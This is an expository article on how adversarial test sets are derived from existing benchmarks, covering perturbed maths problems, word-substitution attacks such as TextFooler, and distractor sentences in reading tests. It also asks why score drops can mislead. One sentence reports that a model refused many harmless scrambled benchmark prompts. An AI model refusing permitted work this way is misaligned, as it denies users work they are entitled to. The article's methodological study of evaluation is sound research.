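# Adversarial Test Sets Derived from Existing Benchmarks: How They Are Made and When They Mislead

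## What a derived adversarial test set is and what it assumes

A derived adversarial test set is an existing benchmark that researchers have edited, relabelled or filtered, usually to make it harder for AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with an answer key, which a program uses to mark each system's output. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to generate text. A model's accuracy is the share of questions on which its answer agrees with the key. The original benchmark is the seed benchmark, and the new test is the derived set.

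Researchers edit old questions largely because good new ones are expensive to write. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite a cost of more than $120,000 for GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. A script or a language model can edit existing questions for far less, provided the answers to the edited questions are correct.

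### One question and its edits

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems with 1,319 test questions. In one of them, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes four into muffins, and sells the rest for $2 each. The answer key lists her daily earnings as $18, because (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) applies eight kinds of edit, or perturbation, to every test question, producing 10,552 new questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted them, and human annotators corrected the drafts.

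The answer to the duck question is still 18 if the question is reworded or given a distractor, which is an added sentence that should not affect the answer. For example, the added sentence could say that Janet feeds two eggs to her parrot and a neighbour gives her two more to replace them. Another version changes the four numbers to 20, 5, 6 and 3, so the answer becomes (20 − 5 − 6) × 3 = 27. Another leaves out the number of eggs, and a good response points out that this number is missing and is needed to answer the question.

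GPT-4 answered 93.25% of the seed questions correctly and 85.58% of the edited ones. The difference, 7.67 percentage points, is the score drop. Some researchers divide it by the seed accuracy, which gives a relative drop of 8.2%.

### Notation and the central assumption

Write a seed item as (x, y), where x is the text of the question and y is the answer in the key. A perturbation T turns x into T(x), and the derived item is the pair (T(x), y′). If M(x) is the answer that model M gives to x, then over n items

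seed accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[M(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

derived accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[M(T(xᵢ)) = y′ᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The score drop is the first quantity minus the second.

Treating that number as a fact about the model assumes that a competent reader would answer T(x) with y′. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) require the procedure that turns old examples into new ones to produce answers that a human judges correct for the new text, and examples that stay close, in some sense, to the old ones. An item is invalid if its y′ is wrong, or if the text supports no single answer.

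The formulas cannot detect invalid items because they compare the model's answers with the key, not with a competent reader's answers. Suppose the seed key is perfect and 5% of the derived items have a wrong y′. A model that gives a competent reader's answer to every question will score 100% on the seed items and 95% on the derived ones, a five-point drop even though it made no mistakes.

The notation also covers derived sets that contain no new text. If T leaves x unchanged and only y changes, the result is a relabelled benchmark. If neither changes and the researchers only discard some items, the result is a filtered benchmark.

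### When the answer stays, and when it changes

The simplest edits rely on label preservation, meaning that the seed item's answer is still correct after the edit (y′ = y). Examples include rewording, adding distractors, and the typing errors and stray spaces that *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) adds to popular benchmarks. These edits take little work because nobody has to work out a new answer, but the old answer is only sure to hold if the edit does what its author intended. GPT-4's edits often did not. Li and colleagues found distractors that altered the answer, changes nobody had asked for, and questions that made no sense or had become too hard for grade school. Their annotators revised 18.85% of the variations.

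Other edits change the facts of the question and require recomputing the answer by the same method. The usual technique is to turn a seed question into a template with slots for names and numbers, as *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) did for GSM8K. A correct formula gives a correct y′, provided the formula still matches what the new text means. One of the GSM-Plus edits replaces Janet's three breakfast eggs with "1/4" and the $2 price with $2.50. Unless the wording makes the meaning clear, a reader could take "1/4" as a quarter of one egg, which gives $29.375, or a quarter of the day's eggs, which gives $20.

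In the remaining case, the edit is meant to change the correct answer, so y′ ≠ y, and the test is whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits that change an item's label. One item pairs two photographs with the true statement that two chow dogs are face to face in one of them. Replacing the dogs with cats makes the statement false. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of this, because they use the term for edits that change the model's answer but not the correct one. Li and colleagues call all eight of their edits adversarial, including those that change the correct answer.

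The difference affects what a good score means. A program that stored the seed benchmark's answer key and ignored every edit would score 100% on a valid answer-preserving set but zero on the kind of set Gardner and colleagues built.

### Blind edits and searched edits

An edit is blind if nobody consults a model's answers while making it, and searched if someone tries several versions and keeps one that a model gets wrong. The model that guides the search or selects the items is the adversary model.

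Jia and Liang compared both kinds using the same seed benchmark, SQuAD, in which a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers a question by picking out a phrase. One paragraph describes how John Elway won a Super Bowl at age 38. When they appended a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a system that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean". Crowdworkers prepared up to five such sentences for each question. The blind version of the test added one of them at random. The searched version ran the system on each one and kept whichever produced the worst answer.

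| | Original | Blind | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF Ensemble, a 2017 reading system | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |
| Human readers | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The scores are F1, a measure of word overlap between an answer and the key. People's scores fell by 3.4 points with the blind sentences and 13.1 with the searched ones, and Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger loss to the selection itself. If five groups of readers answer the same question, the worst of the five results will often contain a mistake unrelated to the added sentence. A searched set therefore estimates something close to a model's worst case, and its drop is not comparable with one from a blind set.

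Researchers who search for edits that make a model fail often report an attack success rate, the share of items the model first answered correctly that it gets wrong after the edit. They also look for transfer, which is when items built to defeat one model also defeat a second. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) kept only the automatic attacks that transferred between the models used in the search. Gardner and colleagues avoided adversary models because they thought these would bias the data towards failures peculiar to one model.

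### Three reasons for building one

Some researchers use derived test sets to test robustness, or whether a model's answers stay the same after changes that should not affect them. Others use them to detect contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. A model that has memorised a question should tend to repeat the old answer after a small edit that changes the meaning, and it may get a paraphrase wrong even though the meaning is the same. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) sets out both predictions.

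The other reason is to restore difficulty to a benchmark that has become too easy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell the models apart reliably and are near the highest observed. They found saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Some developers have stopped reporting scores on the old tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which several leading models had passed 90%.

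One set can rarely serve all of these purposes, because their requirements conflict. A robustness test needs edited items that are as hard as the seed items; otherwise, the drop in scores will reflect the change in difficulty. A contamination test also needs equally hard items, but they must differ enough from the originals that remembering the originals doesn't help. A set meant to restore difficulty needs items that are harder than the seed items, so it can't meet the requirement of equal difficulty.

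Sun and colleagues tested whether 20 ways of updating a benchmark satisfy even the contamination requirements. They took ten models that showed no sign of having seen five benchmarks, updated the benchmarks with each method, and then trained the models on the originals. An update has high fidelity if an untainted model gets the same questions right and wrong before and after it. It has high contamination resistance if training on the original benchmark doesn't change a model's results on the updated one. Leaving a benchmark unedited gives perfect fidelity but often poor resistance. Replacing arithmetic questions with history questions generally gives good resistance but poor fidelity. None of the 20 methods scored well on both measures, and none had better resistance than the unedited version on every one of the five benchmarks.

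The choice of edit can change the conclusion. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made two versions of each of 279 competition problems, both with new answers. One version can be solved by the original method, and the other requires a harder one. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.27% on the originals, 94.98% on the simple edits and 78.49% on the hard ones. A researcher who tested only the simple edits would have called the model robust, but might have suspected memorisation after testing only the hard ones. Huang and colleagues found signs of memorisation when they read the wrong answers, some of which applied the old method to the new problem. The 16-point drop alone could not have shown that the model had memorised anything.

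Some recent sets mix the purposes. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) set out to write variants of GSM8K-style problems that no model could have memorised, at about the original difficulty. Their procedure also discards many rewrites on which three reference models agree, because these may be too easy. With the filter at a medium setting, the average relative drop in performance was between 3.28% and 13.53%, depending on the seed set. At the strictest setting, it reached about 28%. Much of that larger drop reflects the filter, so it is not an estimate of memorisation.

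The purpose of derived test sets has changed as researchers' concerns have changed. Jia and Liang's 2017 test targeted reading systems that seemed close to human scores, and the sets from 2020 and 2021 mostly tested sentence classification. By 2024 the main concern was contamination, and the most popular source benchmark was GSM8K. *VAR-MATH* (2025) extended the template method to the AMC and AIME mathematics competitions, and work in 2026 also covers knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU. Many of the large early drops in score came from models that are now obsolete. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports results for seven types of edit to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Distracting text caused a collapse in accuracy only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and changes of format and wording had little effect on the stronger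 models.

### Why a score might fall

A score drop alone does not establish that the model is brittle, which is the explanation researchers usually have in mind. A brittle model can solve the problem, but an irrelevant change makes it fail.

The model may instead have memorised the seed items, in which case the seed score was too high and the derived score is nearer the truth. In *MemoReason* (2026), nine models answered questions about documents in which invented names had replaced the real ones. All nine did significantly worse on questions whose right answer changed with the names, and only three did on questions whose answer stayed the same. That pattern fits a conflict between remembered facts and the text, although the two groups contain different questions. Inferring memorisation from a small drop is also unsafe. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted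 every noun from MNLI, an old benchmark in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Models that answered without reasoning first kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance. The same pattern appeared on 368 new items that no model could have seen, so a better explanation than leaked test items was that the remaining words, such as negations, reveal the answer.

The new items may simply be harder. Janet's parrot is a mild example, since a careful reader must subtract two eggs and add two back. Singh and colleagues found that models often failed on rewrites that gave a remainder as a percentage when another version stated the remainder directly. Rewriting can also make an item easier. One seed question asked for a month's wages without saying how many weeks to count, and the rewrite specified four.

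A wrong key lowers the score of every model that answers correctly, as the five-point example showed, whereas selection against a particular model lowers that model's score most. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that filtering caused the largest drops in score for models that shared a base with the adversary model. The filtered sets also contained a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed, so sets selected this way tend to have more doubtful keys.

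Some drops in score come from how a model responds to odd-looking input. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 reversible scrambles to AIME problems and told each model how to undo them. The leading models mostly handled the scrambles, except for Claude 4.6 Opus, which refused many of the prompts. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items without nouns. By raw accuracy, it kept 22% of its above-chance performance. Correcting for the repeated answer raised that to 49%.

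Finally, the difference may be due to chance. A model with 90% accuracy on 100 seed questions has a standard error of three points, so a 95% interval extends about six points either way. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that many evaluations lack the statistics to support their conclusions. GSM-Symbolic uses 100 seed questions. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of its 25 models with an analysis that allows for some questions being harder than others, and only eight showed a statistically significant change. The template variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for that removed the significance in half of the remaining cases.

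## Rewording attacks and the automatic checks on meaning

A reworded item is usually valid only if the seed answer is still correct. From about 2018, several groups wrote programs that reword an item repeatedly until a particular model gets it wrong. Most of these programs attack classifiers, models that sort texts into a few categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. A program may try hundreds of edits to a single review, far too many for a person to check, so it uses automatic similarity measures to test whether each edit has kept the meaning.

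### TextFooler step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which later researchers often used for comparison. Its main target was BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers adapt to a classification task with some extra training. TextFooler needs only the model's predicted label and its confidence in each label. For a text X with the correct label Y, F(X) is the model's confidence in Y. The program works as follows.

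1. It deletes each word w in turn and scores the word by the fall in confidence, I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w). If the deletion changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. The program ranks the words by score and drops very common ones, such as "the" and "when".
2. Starting with the top word, it fetches up to 50 of that word's nearest neighbours in a word embedding, a table that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Neighbours with a cosine similarity below 0.7 don't qualify.
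3. It discards neighbours that are a different part of speech from the original word.
4. It tries each remaining neighbour in the sentence. A second program, the Universal Sentence Encoder, scores the similarity of the text before and after the change, and TextFooler discards the neighbour if the score is too low.
5. If any surviving substitute changes the model's prediction, the program keeps the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise, it makes the substitution that lowers confidence in Y the most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if the words run out.

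Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a review is positive, but 60% confident when the word "riveting" is missing. The word's score is the drop in confidence, 0.35. If confidence fell to 30% instead, the prediction would change to negative, and the score would also include the rise in confidence in the negative label, from 5% to 70%. The score would then be 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.3.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors u and v:

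cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The sentence check in step 4 uses the same formula on vectors for whole passages. Jin and colleagues describe that step in their prose as a comparison with the original text, but their pseudocode compares each candidate with the partly edited version. If the check follows the pseudocode, several small changes of meaning could add up without failing it.

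On short film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words and queried the model an average of 166 times per review. The ranking in step 1 accounted for much of the drop. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random, BERT scored 68.3%.

Some of the resulting errors are plainly the model's. One review complained that a film's characters were in "contrived situations" and "totally" estranged from reality. TextFooler changed these words to "engineered circumstances" and "fully", and an older classifier switched its prediction from negative to positive.

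### Other sources of substitutes

Other attacks keep much of this procedure but find their substitutes elsewhere. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. TextBugger, from 2018, misspells words as well as replacing them. The idea is that a person easily corrects the misspelling but the model no longer recognises the word, as *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) explains.

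SememePSO uses HowNet, a dictionary that breaks each sense of a word into basic units of meaning called sememes. It treats two words as interchangeable if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. Unlike TextFooler, it searches using particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a group of edited versions and repeatedly moves them towards the most successful ones.

Two attacks from 2020 use BERT to suggest words. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, so it can rank words that fit a given position. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) describes one of them, BAE, as masking part of the text and using BERT to fill the gap. In *BAE* (2020), Garg and Ramakrishnan use these predictions both to replace words and to insert new ones, working through the text in order of importance.

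*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) masks words only to rank them by importance. It leaves the original word in place when generating substitutes, because a masked sentence such as "I like the ___" doesn't show whether the missing word was "cat" or "dog". On Yelp reviews, the attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words. TextFooler changed 12.8% of the words and cut accuracy to 6.6%.

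Syntactic paraphrase changes the structure of a sentence instead of individual words, such as by moving a clause to the front or turning an active sentence into a passive one. A system that Iyyer and colleagues built in 2018 takes a sentence and a grammatical template, then writes a paraphrase that fits the template. Comparing word vectors is little use for checking the meaning, since the new sentence may not match the old one word by word. The attacker has to rely on the paraphrasing model or a check on the whole sentence.

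### Attack success rate

Researchers usually summarise these attacks by their success rate. In the notation used earlier,

attack success rate = Σ 1[M(xᵢ) = yᵢ and M(T(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ] / Σ 1[M(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

If the attacker changes only the items that the model originally got right, the attack's success rate is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after the attack to accuracy before it. For BERT on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, that is 1 − 11.5/86.0 = 86.6%.

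Papers define the success rate differently. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) uses all the perturbed texts as the denominator. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) generates 48 rewrites of each item and counts a success if at least one works. The same method would usually score lower with only one rewrite per item.

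A more serious weakness of the formula is that yᵢ is the original answer, which an edit can make wrong. If an edit turns praise into criticism and the classifier correctly changes its prediction to negative, the formula still counts this as a successful attack. Suppose an attack has a success rate of 80%, but the original answer remains correct for only 60% of the successful edits. The model has then made a real mistake on 48% of the items it first got right (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48).

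### What the automatic checks miss

Word embeddings are a poor guide to meaning because they are built from the contexts in which words appear, and antonyms appear in similar ones. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used embedding. BERT's suggestions have the same problem, since "good" and "bad" both fit the blank in "the film was ___". Li, Ma and colleagues therefore used a dictionary to remove antonyms when attacking sentiment classifiers.

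TextFooler uses vectors that Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted to reduce this problem. Using a method called counter-fitting, they pulled 31,828 pairs of synonyms together and pushed 12,802 pairs of antonyms apart, while otherwise trying to preserve the original distances. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were words such as "costly" and "overpriced".

A substitution can still reverse a review's meaning without using a dictionary antonym. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a review praised a film's makers for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which TextFooler changed to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction went from positive to negative, and most readers would probably agree with the new prediction.

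In another review, a film that was "hardly memorable" became "just memorable". The two adverbs are close in meaning in "we had hardly started" and "we had just started", but here the substitution removes a negation. An embedding with one vector per word cannot represent this difference between contexts.

Sentence encoders consider the surrounding words, but they tend to give a high similarity score to two sentences that share most of their words, even if the few words that differ change the meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this on news items that TextFooler had attacked. They replaced between one and ten words with synonyms, antonyms or random words and measured the similarity to the original. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even when the replacements were common words picked at random,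 the score stayed at roughly 0.8 or above, and many attacks set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. Other encoders behaved similarly.

The edit rate, or share of words changed, is even less closely related to meaning. Changing "hardly" to "just" altered one word in eight, and adding a single "not" can reverse a review of any length. A good paraphrase may change nearly every word, so a limit on the edit rate would reject it while accepting the added "not".

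Grammar checks miss grammatical errors as well as changes of meaning. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, had found no mistakes, and gave verbs the wrong endings. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors. TextFooler's part-of-speech check can also miss errors. Jin and colleagues found that the program had changed "One man shows the ransom money" to "One man testify the ransom money", which the check allowed because both words are verbs. A perfect grammar checker would catch that mistake, but it would still accept a well-formed sentence with the opposite meaning.

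Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ))

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the i-th word in its context. Researchers use low perplexity as a sign of fluent writing. But a fluent sentence can contradict the original. One review in Roth and colleagues' data concluded that a film "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye", and their program learned to delete "fails to". Typing errors cause the opposite problem, since they raise perplexity even when any reader can see what the writer meant.

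### Audits of the attacks

Morris and colleagues measured how much TextFooler's success depends on lenient checks. They asked crowdworkers whether substitutions preserved meaning, and used the answers to raise the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. Morris and colleagues report that TextFooler's word threshold had been 0.5, but Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7. Morris and colleagues also switched to a BERT-based sentence encoder and added LanguageTool, but left the search procedure unchanged. The table shows the attack success rate against BERT with each set of checks.

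| Benchmark | Original checks | Stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold mattered most. On Rotten Tomatoes, removing it raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% for removing the sentence threshold and 11.6% for removing the grammar check.

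Strict thresholds also reject good substitutions, so these figures do not show that every lost attack was invalid. Chiang and Lee found that a word's vector is often closer to other forms of the same word than to its true synonyms. Raising the threshold therefore favours changes such as "film" to "films", and an edit of this kind survived in one of Morris and colleagues' examples. Their results show that BERT resisted most of the substitutions that passed very strict checks, but not how it would handle freer rewording.

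Lenient checks had also distorted comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues applied the same checks to both search methods, the genetic algorithm had a slightly higher success rate, at 95.0% against 91.1% with the lenient settings and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones. However, it needed over 40 times as many queries.

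Chiang and Lee used WordNet to classify all 26,600 word substitutions in 4,140 news items that PWWS had successfully attacked. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense that the original text required. Another 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense, and about 3.8% were different forms of the same word. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but "urge" can't replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it".

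They also counted the synonyms among the first 30 substitutes that other methods suggest, before any checks. On average, a list from the counter-fitted vectors contained 0.22 synonyms in the right sense. A list from BERT contained 0.14 if the original word was visible and 0.08 if it was masked. BERT's lists sometimes included antonyms, while those from the counter-fitted vectors contained none. (Chiang and Lee attribute the masked method to BERT-Attack and the visible one to BAE, the reverse of what Li, Ma and colleagues describe.)

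However, synonymy is a stricter standard than label preservation. A report about football is still sports news after a clumsy substitution, so many of the edits that Chiang and Lee call invalid probably did not change the correct label. They also did not ask people to rate the suggestions that WordNet lists as neither synonyms nor antonyms.

In other tasks, a small change in meaning is more likely to change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that asks whether one sentence follows from another. If the first says that a kid in a red hat is running, it follows that "a kid is running", but not that "a girl is running". Even a perfect synonym can change the answer to some questions. Morris and colleagues imagine a test of whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" could change the correct answer.

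Roth and colleagues checked the labels directly in a small study. They further trained a paraphrasing language model, rewarding it for lowering a classifier's confidence in the correct answer. A rewrite earned a reward only if it passed automatic checks for contradiction, similarity, acceptable English and length. Three of the authors then judged rewrites of 41 financial news sentences without knowing which method had produced them.

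The trained model's rewrites kept the original label in 59% of cases, and those from the strongest word-level attack in 50%. The untrained paraphraser's rewrites always kept the label, but they fooled the classifier on only 11.3% to 21.4% of the full test set, depending on how the text was generated, compared with up to 88.1% for the trained version. The untrained paraphraser's label result also comes from just 18 sentences, the ones it had attacked successfully. With so few sentences, the difference between 59% and 50% is too small to rank the two attacks. Judgements in other studies vary. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) found that participants gave 71.86% of the edited texts the label in the key, compared with 88.78% of the originals.

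### Why the search finds edits that change the answer

Two steps in TextFooler make changes of meaning more likely. The ranking step picks out the words that most affect the prediction, and if the classifier is accurate, these will often be the words that determine the correct answer. The substitution step then favours whichever neighbour most lowers the classifier's confidence in that answer, which for a positive review will tend to be a less positive word. Only the similarity checks counteract this tendency.

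Even when few substitutions change the correct answer, they can make up most of an attack's apparent successes. Suppose 1,000 substitutions pass the checks and 50 of them change the correct answer. The model changes its prediction on 90% of those 50, as it should, and on 2% of the other 950, by mistake. That gives 45 and 19 changed predictions, so 45 of the 64 apparent successes, or 70%, are invalid items.

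If researchers applied one of these substitutions at random to each seed item and kept every result, 5% of the derived set would be invalid. A search that tries up to 50 substitutions per item and stops when the model's prediction changes would succeed on about 96% of the items, assuming the attempts are independent. About 70% of the items it kept would be invalid. The checks are equally accurate in both cases, but the search gives rare invalid edits many chances to appear.

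As models improve, invalid items make up a larger share of the successful attacks. If the model wrongly changed its prediction on only 0.5% of the harmless substitutions, 90% of the successful attacks would be invalid. Keeping only the attacks that transfer to other models doesn't solve this, because an edit that changes the correct answer should change every good model's prediction.

Roth and colleagues give a clear example from a benchmark in which models classify questions by the type of answer they need. A word-level attack changed "How can I get some free technical information" to "When can I get some free technical information", and the classifier's prediction changed from a description to a number, the category that includes dates. The new prediction is right for the new question, but the attack counts as successful.

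Training a model to write the attacks creates the same incentive. Roth and colleagues trained one that learned to add phone numbers, cut sentences short and contradict the original. They repeatedly adjusted the reward and added rules against some of these tricks, including one against very short sentences. Each rule blocks a known trick, but the model is still rewarded for any other change of meaning that the checks miss.

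### The general problem: edits that change what people see

The underlying problem also arises outside text. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways a model can fail after a small edit. A sensitivity-based adversarial example, the kind TextFooler is supposed to find, changes the model's prediction but not the correct label. An invariance-based adversarial example changes the correct label but not the prediction.

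Write O(x) for the label that people give to an image x, and f(x) for the model's prediction. If the model classified x correctly, an edited image x* is an invariance-based example when

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

where ε limits the size of the edit. People must also be able to give the new image a definite label.

Tramèr and colleagues made such images from MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. For each digit, their program found a similar-looking image of a different digit, shifted or rotated it slightly to improve the match, and changed the original to look more like it. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They then asked 40 people to label a mixture of edited and unedited images. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37 of the 100 automatically edited images. They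 reached the same level of agreement for 88% of the images that one of the researchers edited by hand.

They tested these images on a model whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the test images, no edit within the 0.4 limit could move its prediction away from the original label. On the 100 automatic edits, the model's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time, but matched the labels people gave the edited images only 63% of the time. On the images edited by hand, its predictions matched people's labels just 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but some edits within the limit changed the correct label, and for those images the guaranteed prediction was wrong.

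The same thing can happen in a derived set of reworded questions. On an invalid item, a model that ignores the edit scores better than one that understands it. Training can make this worse. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found that language models trained to resist label-preserving edits can become more likely to miss edits that change the label.

A better measure of similarity would reduce the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect model. A perfect measure would always place two items with the same label closer together than two items with different labels, so anyone who had it could classify a new item by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and copying the label of the closest. For a reading test, a check that never failed would need enough reading ability to pass the test itself. Imperfect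 checks can still be useful, but an attacker's search will tend to find their mistakes.

### Blind edits and current practice

Much recent work instead chooses edits without using the target model's responses, either from a fixed set or by having a language model write paraphrases. Faulty edits still occur, as they did in GSM-Plus, but no search selects for them. Researchers can also give every model the same test.

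*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a library of 68 such edits from IBM Research. Most follow fixed rules, such as doubling a space, dropping an apostrophe or switching to British spelling, and give the same output for the same settings. Others ask a language model to paraphrase a text, change its level of formality, or translate it into another language and back. Users can apply a single edit or chain several together. Earlier researchers often wrote their own versions of each edit, so two papers that both tested "typos" may have used different edits.

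Tran also tested whether the edits preserve meaning, using a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to compare 313 pairs of original and edited texts. The model classified the meaning as unchanged in every pair whose edit affected only formatting, padding or conventions such as the style of quotation marks. The rate was 74% for edits to words, and the average across all the edits meant for robustness testing was 67%. Some scores were low because the model often classified edits such as added statements of urgency or a change of persona as changes in meaning, though these don't necessarily change the answer. Edits that deliberately change the content, such as hidden instructions, averaged 15%.

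Tran also measured edit distance, since a judge could easily approve edits that had barely changed the text. By this measure, the language model's rewrites changed about half of the text, and the judge still accepted many of them. Tran chose edit distance over embedding similarity because embedding similarity tended to match the judge's verdicts and so added less independent information.

Tran fixed two defects that the tests found in the library's own edits. But the tests used only six source texts, so they are better at finding such bugs than at estimating how often each edit preserves an answer. The judge can also be wrong. In one of Tran's examples, a language model rewrote "What is the capital of France" as a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge marked the meaning as the same, even though "Paris" is unlikely to be a good answer to the new question.

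Blind edits also show why the attack success rate can mislead even when every item is valid. One of the library's edits swaps easily confused words, such as "their" and "there". On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, this swap left each model's accuracy almost unchanged but altered around fifty of that model's answers. Some correct answers became wrong, and a similar number of wrong answers became correct. The attack success rate counts only the correct answers that became wrong, so it would be above zero even though the score drop was close to zero.

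## Added sentences that are supposed to be irrelevant

Adding a sentence avoids the main problem with rewording because it leaves the original text unchanged. If the new sentence has no bearing on the question, the seed answer is still correct. Whether it has a bearing is sometimes a matter of logic alone, but it can also depend on what a reader assumes about why the sentence is there.

### AddSent and AddAny

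Jia and Liang chose this approach for SQuAD because they thought reliable paraphrasing was too hard. Their main method, AddSent, is a four-step procedure that deliberately changes the meaning of the question, then states an answer to the changed question.

1. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with near neighbours in a word embedding. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. If no word changes, the program leaves the item alone.
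2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, using a list with one fake answer for each of 26 types. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence. Three others remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

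The added sentence goes at the end of the paragraph because inserting it in the middle could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

The first step does most to keep the answer key correct, because a statement about NBC can't contradict a fact about ABC. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the added sentences that had fooled one system and found only one that a reader could take as answering the question. In that one, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which barely changed the meaning. This is much better than what audits of word substitution found, even though both methods search for a model's failures.

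AddAny adds a sequence of words that need not be grammatical English. It starts with ten random common words and makes repeated passes through them. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever word most lowers the system's expected score. This takes many queries and requires the system's probabilities for all its possible answers. The result is gibberish, and Jia and Liang found no contradictions in the 100 cases they checked.

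AddSent cut the average F1 score of 16 systems from 75.4 to 36.4. On the four systems tested with both methods, the average fell from 75.7 to 31.3 with AddSent and 6.7 with AddAny. As described earlier, people's scores fell far less. When a system failed on AddSent, its answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang did not test people on AddAny.

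The gibberish seems to exploit quirks of individual systems. Gibberish built against one system cut its score to 2.7, but a system with a different design still scored 48.8 on the same text. AddSent's sentences transferred much better between systems.

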